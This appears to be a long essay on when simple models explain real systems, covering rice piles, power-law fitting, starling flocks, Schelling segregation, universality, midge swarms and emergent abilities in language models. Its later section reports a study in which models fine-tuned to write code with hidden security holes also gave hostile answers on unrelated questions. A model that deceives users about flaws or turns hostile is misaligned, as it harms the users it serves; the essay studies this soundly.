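The model's rule doesn't include the shape of the grains, yet shape affected the outcome, and it isn't the only factor that does. In *Anomalous Transport in Conical Granular Piles* (2002), long rice formed a cone on a round disk, with grains free to fall off on every side. Small piles had small avalanches and larger piles had big, almost periodic ones, much as with sand. Other experimenters found power laws in a three-dimensional pile of long rice, with an exponent of about 1.2, and in a cone of glass beads, with an exponent of about 1.5. If both figures are right, doubling the size makes an avalanche about 2.3 times rarer in the rice and 2.8 times rarer in the beads, so even the piles that look critical don't all follow the same power law.

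Theorists have since built models that fit the rice-pile results. In the Oslo model, the slope at which a site gives way changes at random between 1 and 2, to represent the many ways long grains can pack. The model reproduces the results from the narrow pile well, but its inventors already had those results when they wrote the rule, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the model had come first. The original sandpile model did establish that a slowly fed system can become critical without anyone tuning it, but it took experiments to test whether a real heap of sand is such a system.

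### Straight lines that aren't

Power laws also raise a problem for the second premise, that nature shows P. *Relation between self-organized criticality and grain aspect ratio in granular piles* (2012) compared rice, lentils, quinoa and mung beans. Avalanche sizes appeared to follow a power law in three of the four, but only rice also met two further conditions, on how the avalanches change with the size of the system and how the exponents are related.

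The usual way to spot a power law is to plot frequency against size on logarithmic axes, where p(x) = Cx^−α becomes a straight line with slope −α. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested how well this method recovers the exponent from 10,000 numbers generated from a true power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a straight line by least squares to the logarithms of an ordinary histogram gave 1.5 for whole numbers and 1.4 for continuous ones. Lines fitted to cumulative counts came closer to the true value. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.49 and 2.50.

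Those errors occurred even though the data did follow a power law. Data that don't follow one can also produce a plot that looks straight. Multiplying many independent random factors together tends to give a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation of 3 (in natural logarithms), the slope of the plot changes only from −1 at the median to −1.5 at a hundred times the median. That bend is easy to miss in noisy data, and multiplying random factors does not involve a critical state.

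Clauset and colleagues recommend three steps:

- Estimate the exponent and the smallest size from which the power law holds.
- Generate artificial data from the fitted law and measure how often they deviate from it as much as the real data do. If this happens in no more than a tenth of cases, reject the power law.
- Compare the fit with that of rivals such as the log-normal.

They applied these steps to 24 data sets conjectured to follow a power law. They found some consistent with one and ruled it out for others. Passing the test means only that a power law is plausible, and doesn't identify the rules that produced it. Michael Stumpf and his co-authors set stricter criteria, requiring a straight line over at least two orders of magnitude, a theory that generates it, and ample empirical support. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026) apply these criteria to swarms of midges in *Whodunnit?*.

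### Which neighbours does a starling follow?

In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds simulated flocks of birds, which he called boids, by having each bird avoid crowding its neighbours, match their velocity and stay close to them. The flocks look so lifelike that many people take the simulation as an explanation of real flocks. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues reduced the three rules to one. Every particle moves at the same constant speed, and at each time step it takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance, including itself, plus a random error. A particle heading at 0 degrees with two neighbours at 30 and 60 degrees turns to 30 degrees, plus or minus the error. When the errors are small enough and the particles dense enough, most particles end up moving in the same direction.

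*Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2007) compares a rule on which each bird follows the neighbours within a fixed distance with one on which it follows a fixed number of neighbours, however far away they are. In the simulations, both rules produced cohesive flocks as long as nothing disturbed them. Cohesion alone therefore can't show which rule starlings use, so researchers had to measure real flocks to find out.

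Ballerini and colleagues photographed flocks of up to 2,600 starlings from a terrace near Rome's main railway station and reconstructed each bird's position in three dimensions. A starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind. This gap becomes less clear for the second, third and fourth nearest neighbours and is gone by the tenth. The researchers treated this unevenness as an effect of the interaction between birds and took the point where it vanished, on average between the sixth and seventh neighbour, as the interaction's range.

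The flocks differed greatly in density, which made the comparison possible. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed distance, the number of birds in range should differ between these two flocks by a factor of (1.51/0.68)³, or about 11. But the number did not correlate with spacing across the ten flocks (R² = 0.0002). The range in metres grew with the spacing (R² = 0.78), as it must if the number stays the same.

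Ten flocks is a small sample, and the selection was narrow. About 50 of roughly 500 recorded events were usable, and from these the group chose ten large, cohesive flocks with sharp borders that were not too dense for the software. Still, a factor of 11 is large. A more serious limitation is that the group inferred the interaction from the birds' positions, without observing how any bird reacted when a neighbour turned. They grant that they would have missed an interaction that left no trace in those positions. They also point out that dividing every distance by the flock's average spacing gives a mathematically equivalent rule. They prefer counting because it is easier to program into a simulation and because it connects with laboratory experiments in which trained pigeons could distinguish sets of objects by number if the sets had fewer than seven.

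The choice of rule affects the whole flock. Ballerini and colleagues simulated a predator attacking flocks of 200 birds. When each bird responded to neighbours within a fixed distance, the flock most often broke into five groups, many of them single birds. When each responded to a fixed number of neighbours, the flock most often stayed whole. *Transport coefficients of self-propelled particles* (2019) adds that counting neighbours decouples order from density, because every particle averages over the same number of others however crowded it is. Modellers now try to match finer patterns too. Starling flocks are denser at the border than in the middle, and *Density distributions and depth in flocks* (2019) examines how a model might produce this. Reynolds and Vicsek were right that flocks don't need a leader, but the evidence from Rome suggests that starlings don't follow the rule in Vicsek's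 model.

### Segregated boards and segregated cities

The economist Thomas Schelling published his best-known model of segregation in 1971. Households of two kinds occupy squares on a board, and a household is content if at least a certain share of its neighbours, say a third, are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to a vacant square that meets this threshold. If the two kinds are arranged in a chequerboard pattern, every household away from the edge has four neighbours of each kind, and all households are content. But if a few households leave and a few others arrive at random, some of the rest fall below their threshold and move. Each move changes two neighbourhoods and can cause further moves. The board usually ends up divided into large blocks of one kind, with far more segregation than any household required.

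Many American cities are segregated by race, but we can infer very little from this pattern about what their residents want. Mild preferences can segregate a Schelling board, but so can households that refuse to have any neighbours of the other kind, or a law that assigns the two kinds to separate halves of the board. Until 1948, American courts enforced agreements among owners not to sell to Black buyers, and lenders and estate agents discriminated for long afterwards. In 2007 Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed that a Schelling board can segregate even if every household strictly prefers an evenly mixed neighbourhood.

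Researchers have used residential data to test the model in more detail. In 1991 the geographer William Clark compared Schelling's assumptions with surveys of the mix of neighbours people wanted. The preference curves had a different shape from the ones Schelling had assumed, but they still implied that stable mixed neighbourhoods were unlikely. In 2008 the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein looked for tipping points in census data from 1970 to 2000. They found that in most cities the white population of a neighbourhood fell sharply once the minority share passed a certain value, which ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. The value was higher in cities where white residents were more tolerant, as one would expect if preferences contributed to the tipping.

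These numbers fit the mechanism better than the well-known story about mild preferences. At a tipping point of 5 to 20 per cent, white residents still made up most of the neighbourhood, so people content with a third of their neighbours being like them had no reason to leave unless they were acting on what they expected to happen next. William Easterly used census data for the same period and found in 2009 that the tipping model largely failed. White residents had left almost entirely white neighbourhoods at a higher rate than mixed ones. Tipping also wasn't a new prediction, since Morton Grodzins had described it in real neighbourhoods in the 1950s, before Schelling wrote.

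### Universality

Defenders of simple models can reply that the details were never supposed to be right. Very different systems sometimes behave in exactly the same way on a large scale. Near their critical points, fluids and certain magnets have the same critical exponents (the powers in their power laws), although fluids consist of moving molecules and the magnets of atoms fixed in a crystal. Such systems belong to the same universality class. A model in the same class as a real system will give the right exponents, however unrealistic its parts are.

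The renormalization group, a method of repeated coarse-graining, explains why this happens. A toy version fits in a few lines. Suppose that each cell in a long row is black with probability p, independently of the others. Sort the cells into groups of three and give each group the colour of its majority. A group is black if all three cells are or if exactly two are, so the probability for groups is

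p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Starting from 0.6 and repeating the step gives 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Every start above 1/2 approaches 1, and every start below it approaches 0. The step leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 unchanged, so they are called fixed points. Close to 1/2, a small difference from it grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. In real calculations the step changes a whole set of interaction strengths instead of one probability, and growth factors like this one determine the critical exponents. Systems with different starting strengths that approach the same fixed point share its exponents, because coarse-graining has removed their differences.

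In 2014 the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice proposed an account of how "minimal models" explain. One of their examples is a gas of particles that hop along the lines of a hexagonal grid and collide by simple rules. On a large scale it flows like a real fluid, though no fluid consists of such particles. According to Batterman and Rice, the model explains the flow because one can show that the details it gets wrong make no difference, so it doesn't have to be an accurate picture of anything. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2023) defends the same approach and reports that minimal models predict with quantitative accuracy how some flows change from smooth to turbulent.

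The account works well for the grid gas because physicists can prove which details matter. Collisions have to conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and the grid has to be symmetric enough. An earlier version on a square grid failed because its flow depended on direction. So universality means that some details are irrelevant, and a derivation shows which ones.

Batterman and Rice also include models for which no such calculation exists. Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio explains why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females have 100 offspring. Since each offspring has one father and one mother, males average 5 offspring and females 1.25. Parents who produce more sons will then have more grandchildren, until the numbers of males and females are even. The argument holds regardless of how genes or chromosomes determine sex, but it assumes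 that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete mainly with one another, and mothers produce far more daughters than sons, so here too someone has to check whether a species belongs to the class.

Marc Lange objected in 2015 that Batterman and Rice can't account for the one-way relation between a model and the target it explains. Membership of the same class is symmetrical, so if it lets the grid gas explain water, it should also let water explain the grid gas. He also suspected that their account reduces to the ordinary view that a model explains by sharing relevant features with its target, such as conservation of momentum. This seems right for the grid gas, so people who want to use a minimal model need evidence that the target has those features.

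Without such evidence, an appeal to universality can protect a model from any result. A defender of the sandpile model could say that long-grain rice belongs to the universality class and round-grain rice doesn't, then exclude long-grain rice too when it forms a cone. *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* asks whether the absence of a power law in experiments really shows that self-organised criticality isn't universal. It does if "universal" covers all slowly fed piles. If it covers only the piles that turn out to be critical, no experiment can refute the claim, but the claim can't predict what the next pile will do. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) applies Batterman and Rice's idea to a model that treats stock-market crashes as phase transitions, and the same question arises for traders. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) recalls Batterman's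 suggestion that universality could help explain why the higher level is autonomous even for properties as far from physics as pain, but no one has worked out a coarse-graining step for pain, let alone a fixed point.

### Midges as a test

Swarms of midges allow a rare quantitative test of class membership in living animals. A midge that deviates from the swarm's average velocity tends to have neighbours that deviate similarly. The correlation length, ξ, is the distance over which this holds. The relaxation time is how long such a disturbance lasts, and theory predicts that it grows as ξ^z. With z = 2, doubling the correlation length makes disturbances last four times as long.

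Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions*, calculated z for several classes with the renormalization group:

```
class                                     z

ordinary magnets                          2
moving particles without inertia          1.73
superfluids and antiferromagnets          1.5
moving particles with turning inertia     1.35
```

The researchers had separate reasons for putting midges in the last class. The way the correlations fade over time suggests that midges have inertia when they turn, and a midge's neighbours change about as quickly as its velocity, so movement matters too. The calculation gave an exponent of 1.35 without using any parameter fitted to the exponent, and this agrees with the 1.37 ± 0.11 measured in wild swarms.

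This looks like a clear example of transfer by universality, but the measured value depends on the fitting method. Ordinary least squares gives 1.16 ± 0.12 on the same data. Because it underestimates a slope when both quantities contain errors, Cavagna and colleagues used a method that treats both quantities alike. That is a good reason for the choice, but they adopted the method in the same paper that announced the prediction. The data also cover a short range. The swarms had between 69 and 781 insects. If the correlation length grows with the cube root of that number, as the field studies report, it varied by a factor of only about 2.2, far short of Stumpf's two orders of magnitude.

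Other exponents fit much worse. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026), in *Collective animal motion*, compare the theory with field measurements for two exponents that don't involve time. For the exponent that describes how the correlation length grows as the midges get closer to the critical spacing, the theory gives 0.748 and the measurements give 0.35 ± 0.10. For the one that describes how strongly the swarm responds as a whole, the theory gives 1.171 and the measurements give 0.9 ± 0.2. They favour their own rival model, in which a spring-like force pulls Vicsek's particles towards the centre of the swarm. It gives 0.36 and 0.89 for these two exponents, and 1.16 for z. This matches better overall, but they made the vertical spring half as strong as the horizontal ones after looking at a picture of a swarm twice as tall as it was wide.

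Midges in undisturbed laboratory swarms are correlated only over about three body lengths, but disturbing them from outside produces correlations across the swarm. Simulated midges that don't interact can show similar correlations if something moves the centre that attracts them all, as a breeze might in the wild. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo reply that a shared push is not interaction and doesn't put a swarm at a critical point. That is true, but it also means that long-range correlations in the field are not enough to show that the midges produce them by interacting.

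### Evidence for a transfer

The inference from a model to nature is much stronger when someone has measured the rule independently of the pattern. Measurements of starlings' neighbours did this in part, and they counted against the rule that each bird responds to neighbours within a fixed distance. Recordings of how each bird turns after its neighbours turn would be better still. For segregation, surveys of what people want and records of why they move come closer to measuring the rule than any map of where people live.

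A prediction is more convincing if the model was built without using the result. The exponent of 1.35 for midges is the best example here, despite doubts about how to fit the data, because the number could easily have been different. The Oslo model's agreement with the first rice experiment doesn't meet this standard, but its predictions for other piles would. Testing several predictions from one model also helps, because rival rules that agree on one exponent often disagree on the next, as they did for the midges.

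Interventions can separate rules that agree on everything seen so far. The person who watched the lone glider could add more cells to the board. A dead cell with six live neighbours stays dead under Conway's rule but comes alive under half of the 256 candidates. Testing that case halves the list, and testing all eight undetermined cases identifies the rule. Researchers who extend findings from small neural networks to large ones can also intervene on the large network. Flocks are harder to test this way. The predator that broke up the fixed-distance flocks was simulated, and a similar test on starlings would have to compare real flocks' responses to a falcon with each rule's predictions.

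Frette and colleagues carried out an intervention of this kind when they changed the grains and kept the rest of the apparatus. It showed that energy loss through friction, which the original sandpile model left out, matters. But the pile they tested was narrow and held between plates, and long rice in a cone behaved differently. Even a successful intervention therefore supports a transfer only to systems that resemble the tested one in the relevant ways.

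## Sudden abilities in language models and the choice of measure

Developers of language models study small models and extrapolate to large ones, because a very large model costs too much to train many times. This works well for the loss, which falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, but less well for individual tasks. The standard example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes in 2020. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions with fewer than six billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

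Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases like this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they inferred that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Both the definition and the inference are negative. They leave open what makes the ability possible in the larger model, so Kim's complaint applies to them.

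The inference can also fail, because an ability that small models lack can still be predictable if it depends on something else about them that improves steadily. Similarly, a child who is too short for a fairground ride this year may be tall enough next year, and we can use a growth chart to predict when.

"Smaller" and "larger" are not entirely clear either. In Wei and colleagues' list, GPT-3 first beat guessing on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, at 175 billion parameters. DeepMind's Gopher did so at 280 billion, and its Chinchilla, which was trained on more text for its size, at 70 billion. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, were close to guessing with more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which an ability appears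 is not a fixed property of the ability. Under their definition, therefore, an ability is emergent relative to a family of models trained in a particular way.

### All ten symbols or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten symbols, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that its errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.90 when p is 0.99. A researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer would see the score stay near zero at first and then climb steeply as p rises.

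Schaeffer and colleagues combine this with the smooth fall in the loss. The probability of the correct symbol is 2 to the power of minus the loss, if we measure the loss in bits. Here is what happens if every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, starting from one bit per symbol:

```
relative    loss per     one symbol    all ten    average number
size        symbol       right         right      of wrong symbols

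     1      1 bit        50%           0.1%       5.0
    10      0.5 bits     71%           3%         2.9
   100      0.25 bits    84%           18%        1.6
 1,000      0.125 bits   92%           42%        0.8
10,000      0.0625 bits  96%           65%        0.4
```

All the columns describe the same five models. The last one falls steadily, while the fourth starts out looking like zero.

The same reasoning makes the GPT-3 example much less dramatic. If we treat every sum as having three digits, accuracies of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because many of the sums have four digits, GPT-3 doesn't process numbers one digit at a time, and a mistake in carrying can make several digits wrong at once. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that errors are not independent, but think the approximation matches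 the published curves well enough.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 and its successors with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. They kept the models' outputs and changed only how they scored them. Under exact match, longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted how many tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes) someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

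In a second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined the scores of zero. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent will score zero on a 50-question test about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers generated more questions, every model did better than chance, including the smallest. They could query only four model sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters and the next with 6.7 billion. Even a gradual rise can look like a leap when nothing is measured in between.

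The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier annotator had marked by hand appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. To interpret that figure, we need to know how many of the tasks used one of these measures as their main score. If most did, most emergent abilities would appear there whatever their cause. A test with LaMDA gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

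"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps that the researchers produced on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct pictures appeared. This proves that a measure can create a jump, but not that measures created the jumps in language models. The experiments on GPT-3 and LaMDA are better evidence for that claim.

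The power calculation fits long answers better than multiple choice, where the model picks only one option. The score on a single multiple-choice question jumps when the probability of the right option passes a cutoff. With two options, raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.49 earns nothing, and raising it to 0.51 earns the full point. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if they crossed the cutoff at widely different model sizes, the average would rise gradually. A sudden rise in the average means that many questions crossed it at about the same size, which the scoring rule alone doesn't explain. Wei and colleagues had made a related point in 2022, calling the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" because many emergent abilities involve choosing among given options.

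### When only the whole answer will do

Exact match is the right measure for many purposes. A bill payment, for example, won't reach the right account if even one digit of the account number is wrong. By that measure, GPT-3 really did go from 8 per cent to 80. An all-or-nothing score is a coarse-graining of a model's answers, since it puts answers with one wrong digit and answers with ten into the same macro-state, "wrong". As with other coarse-grainings, the choice of score depends on what people want to know.

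Schaeffer and colleagues accept most of this. They concede that the best measure arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. They also deny claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. "Mirage" is too strong a word for their conclusion, because a steep curve for whole answers and a smooth curve for single symbols are both correct descriptions of the same models.

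*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the criticism to be about unpredictability, which seems the best reading. Someone who sees the loss halve between the first two rows of the table can assume it will keep halving and predict 65 per cent for the largest model. Someone who has only the scores for whole answers, 0.1 and 3 per cent, has very little basis for a prediction. Whether the ability "cannot be predicted by extrapolation" therefore depends on which quantity the forecaster extrapolates, and Hempel and Oppenheim said much the same about deduction.

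However, it is easier to find a smooth quantity after the jump than to use that quantity to predict the jump. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance, so these models were making progress that the scores did not show. Still, they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. Predicting this requires knowing how loss on a task translates into success on it, and for most tasks there is no formula as simple as p¹⁰. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the criticism did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

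### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 test sets, whatever their size. This helps explain why size is an unreliable guide to ability across model families. A small model trained on plenty of good text can reach a lower loss than a large one trained on too little, and Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU.

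On eight of the test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring rule had produced the threshold. For the two sets of examination questions, they measured the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, both of which change continuously. The threshold remained on both measures. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to the level achieved by giving each of the four options a probability of 1/4. This scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75 on every question (lower is better) and requires no knowledge of the subject.

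This is good evidence that a continuous measure doesn't always remove the flat stretch. But they ran this check only on the multiple-choice questions, not on the mathematics problems, where exact match could well have hidden progress. They also found a bend rather than a jump. In their formula, performance is zero above the threshold and rises with improvement below it, but the formula doesn't require this rise to start steeply.

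They propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition has the same negative form as the old one, but it is more useful to a forecaster because developers can predict the loss of a planned model fairly well. However, they learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it. The threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, since the loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

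#### One ability behind many

Krakauer and colleagues summarise a different explanation from Lu and colleagues. Researchers usually test models by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question. Larger models are better at using these examples, which is called in-context learning, and respond better to training on written instructions. If both improve predictably, a sudden gain on dozens of benchmarks could come from one or two general skills rather than dozens of new abilities.

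Some of the cases Wei and colleagues list fit this explanation. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with mathematics problems only when the model had around 100 billion parameters or more. Training on instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped a model with 68 billion. Another group soon got a similar benefit with a model of 11 billion.

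The results of Du and colleagues allow a rough check of this explanation. All four test sets with a threshold used solved examples in the prompt, and none of the four sets without examples showed a threshold. This fits the explanation, but four more sets with solved examples improved smoothly from the start, so a model's skill at using examples can't fully explain the thresholds. Du and colleagues think difficulty explains the difference, since the four sets with a threshold need broader knowledge or several steps of reasoning. That is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

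### Lucky and unlucky runs

Most published curves show one model at each size. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training text, so a second run with another seed could turn out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a version of addition, using 200 seeds at each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

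At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, models that could add the longer numbers and models that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. Zhao and colleagues could plot either a smooth curve or a sudden one by choosing the seed, using models with the same training data and settings.

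Chance can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose that every training run scores either 0 or 90 per cent, and that the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three model sizes. The average score then rises steadily, from 18 to 45 to 72 per cent. A developer who trains one model at each size will see scores of 0, 0 and 90 with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32, and 0, 90 and 90 with the same probability. The developer therefore has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, and luck determines whether it appears at the second or third size.

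To check for an artefact of scoring, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst symbol of each answer, and still found the two groups. In this respect their results go against Schaeffer and colleagues, because each model either had learned the method or had not. The results also go against the idea that each ability appears at a fixed scale. There was a minimum size, since no single-layer model could add the longer numbers however wide it was, but some runs succeeded at much smaller sizes than most did.

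They then ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With half a billion parameters and 10 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, the models again split into two groups, one scoring close to zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all did about as well as guessing or better. The split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The loss on the general training text did not split.

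A model that scores near zero on a multiple-choice test isn't answering with one of the letters, so the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the format. That is a kind of ability, but hardly the sudden gain in knowledge or reasoning that people worry about. Resetting part of a trained model is also only a substitute for retraining it from scratch, and the models in the other experiments were tiny. It remains unclear how much luck matters for the largest models, because hardly anyone can afford to train one 80 times.

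There is now some agreement about what the curves can show, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps, while others persist, as in the two groups of runs. It also treats an abrupt curve as neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the sense used in physics. For most of the 137 abilities on a list by Wei, no one has tested what happens inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) starts from the criticism of scores and looks for sudden changes with continuous internal measures instead.

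### Forecasting an ability before training

The practical question is whether developers can predict a model's abilities before paying to train it. Berti and colleagues list several methods, most of which involve looking for a quantity that changes visibly in small models while the score of interest is still flat.

- **Repeated sampling.** With a method called PassUntil, researchers let a small model try again and again until an answer passes. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on 100 questions, but with enough attempts its success rate becomes measurable, and researchers can follow it as models grow.
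- **Two-step prediction.** Forecasters first predict the loss from the planned amount of computing, and then the score from the loss, using models already trained. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this works well for tasks that improve from the start. For a task with a threshold that no model has crossed, there are no scores above chance from which to estimate the second step.
- **Proxy tasks.** Here researchers look for other tasks that small models can already do and whose scores tend to move with the one that matters.

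Another method is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task in question. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others in which fine-tuned models acquired an ability at a smaller scale than models without fine-tuning. This suggests that some small models could have learned the task, but their ordinary training included too few examples of it.

Splitting a benchmark into easier and harder halves can also help. Suppose that at three successive sizes a model family scores 50, 60 and 50 per cent on the easier half and 30, 20 and 30 per cent on the harder half. The average is 40 per cent each time, so if both halves improve at larger sizes, the ability seems to appear suddenly. Berti and colleagues report that opposite trends like these can create an illusion of stagnation.

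Each of these methods has a weakness that its users can't easily detect in advance. Berti and colleagues warn that the link between loss and performance can fail completely when the task differs enough from the training text. If Zhao and colleagues are right about luck, a forecast must give both the probability that a run succeeds and the score it gets if it does. A developer who has trained only one model at each size can't estimate that probability.

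Performance that stays flat as models grow does not show that the approach has reached its limit. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers reasonably suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the significant changes that the GPT-3 team had proposed.

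#### What this means for dangerous capabilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* describes abrupt gains as a significant challenge for anyone who has to ensure that a large model is safe. Schaeffer drew a more reassuring conclusion. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents the argument about measures as perhaps a reason to stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

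That conclusion is too strong. If a harmful project needs ten steps to work, and each works independently with probability p, the project succeeds with probability p¹⁰, which can rise steeply even when p rises smoothly. The argument is reassuring only if somebody has identified the steps, measured performance on them in smaller models and used the results to forecast what larger models will do. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves recommend continuous measures for forecasting, and much larger tests wherever people prefer an all-or-nothing score.

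Even exact-match scoring can understate the danger of misuse, because someone who can recognise a working answer may keep asking until they get one. If each attempt independently has a 3 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An evaluator who asks a model 100 questions and sees no success can't rule out a 3 per cent success rate, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20. It is therefore risky to call a model safe because an ability is described as "absent in smaller models".

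A risk can grow with scale without being emergent. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common false beliefs, larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more of those beliefs. Wei and colleagues cite this result when they advise watching for risks that increase with scale, whether or not those risks are emergent.

### Behaviour that nobody trained for

"Emergent" is also used for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, which is easy to confuse with the use based on size. Wei and colleagues add that few-shot tasks are unpredictable "in the sense that these tasks are not explicitly included in pre-training", which concerns where an ability comes from rather than how performance changes with model size. Following instructions, which is on their list, counts as emergent by size because instruction training helped only the larger models, but it is not emergent in the other sense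 because those models were explicitly trained to do it.

Emergent misalignment is a case of the opposite kind. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. In their survey, Berti and colleagues report that narrow tuning, or a small amount of contaminated data, can produce broad misalignment.

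This finding does not depend on comparing models of different sizes. Here "emergent" refers to the difference between what the developers trained the model to do and what it did. The power calculation therefore does not apply, but the measure still matters in the ordinary way, because somebody has to choose the questions and decide which answers count as misaligned.

Fine-tuning caused the behaviour. The large body of human writing used to train the model presumably includes many characters who do harm in more than one way, so perhaps examples of one sort of harm make the others more probable too.

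The two uses call for different ways of predicting danger. A developer who worries about abilities that appear with size can measure a series of smaller models and extrapolate, with all the difficulties described above. Extrapolating from size is little help against side effects of fine-tuning, which can appear in a model whose size hasn't changed. To find those, the developer has to compare the model before and after tuning, on questions unrelated to the purpose of the tuning. This has been easier since 2025, because people know of at least one such effect and can look for it. In Kim's terms, they can predict it inductively, from earlier cases, but their questions will not cover a kind of side effect that nobody has seen yet.

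## Levels inside trained networks

Benchmark scores and losses describe a model's outputs, so they can't show whether anything inside it has reorganised. Krakauer and colleagues think a claim of emergence requires evidence of that reorganisation. By their criterion, anyone who calls a language model's ability emergent must identify coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain or predict its behaviour. These variables must make it unnecessary to know the network's parameters or activations (the numbers its units output for a given input), just as the gas law makes it unnecessary to follow the atoms.

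They list five conditions, and think the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simple description.
- **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly as some control variable changes, as at a phase transition, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
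- **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
- **Novel bases.** The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements in which it can encode regularities.
- **Generalisation.** What the system acquired for one task helps it with different ones.

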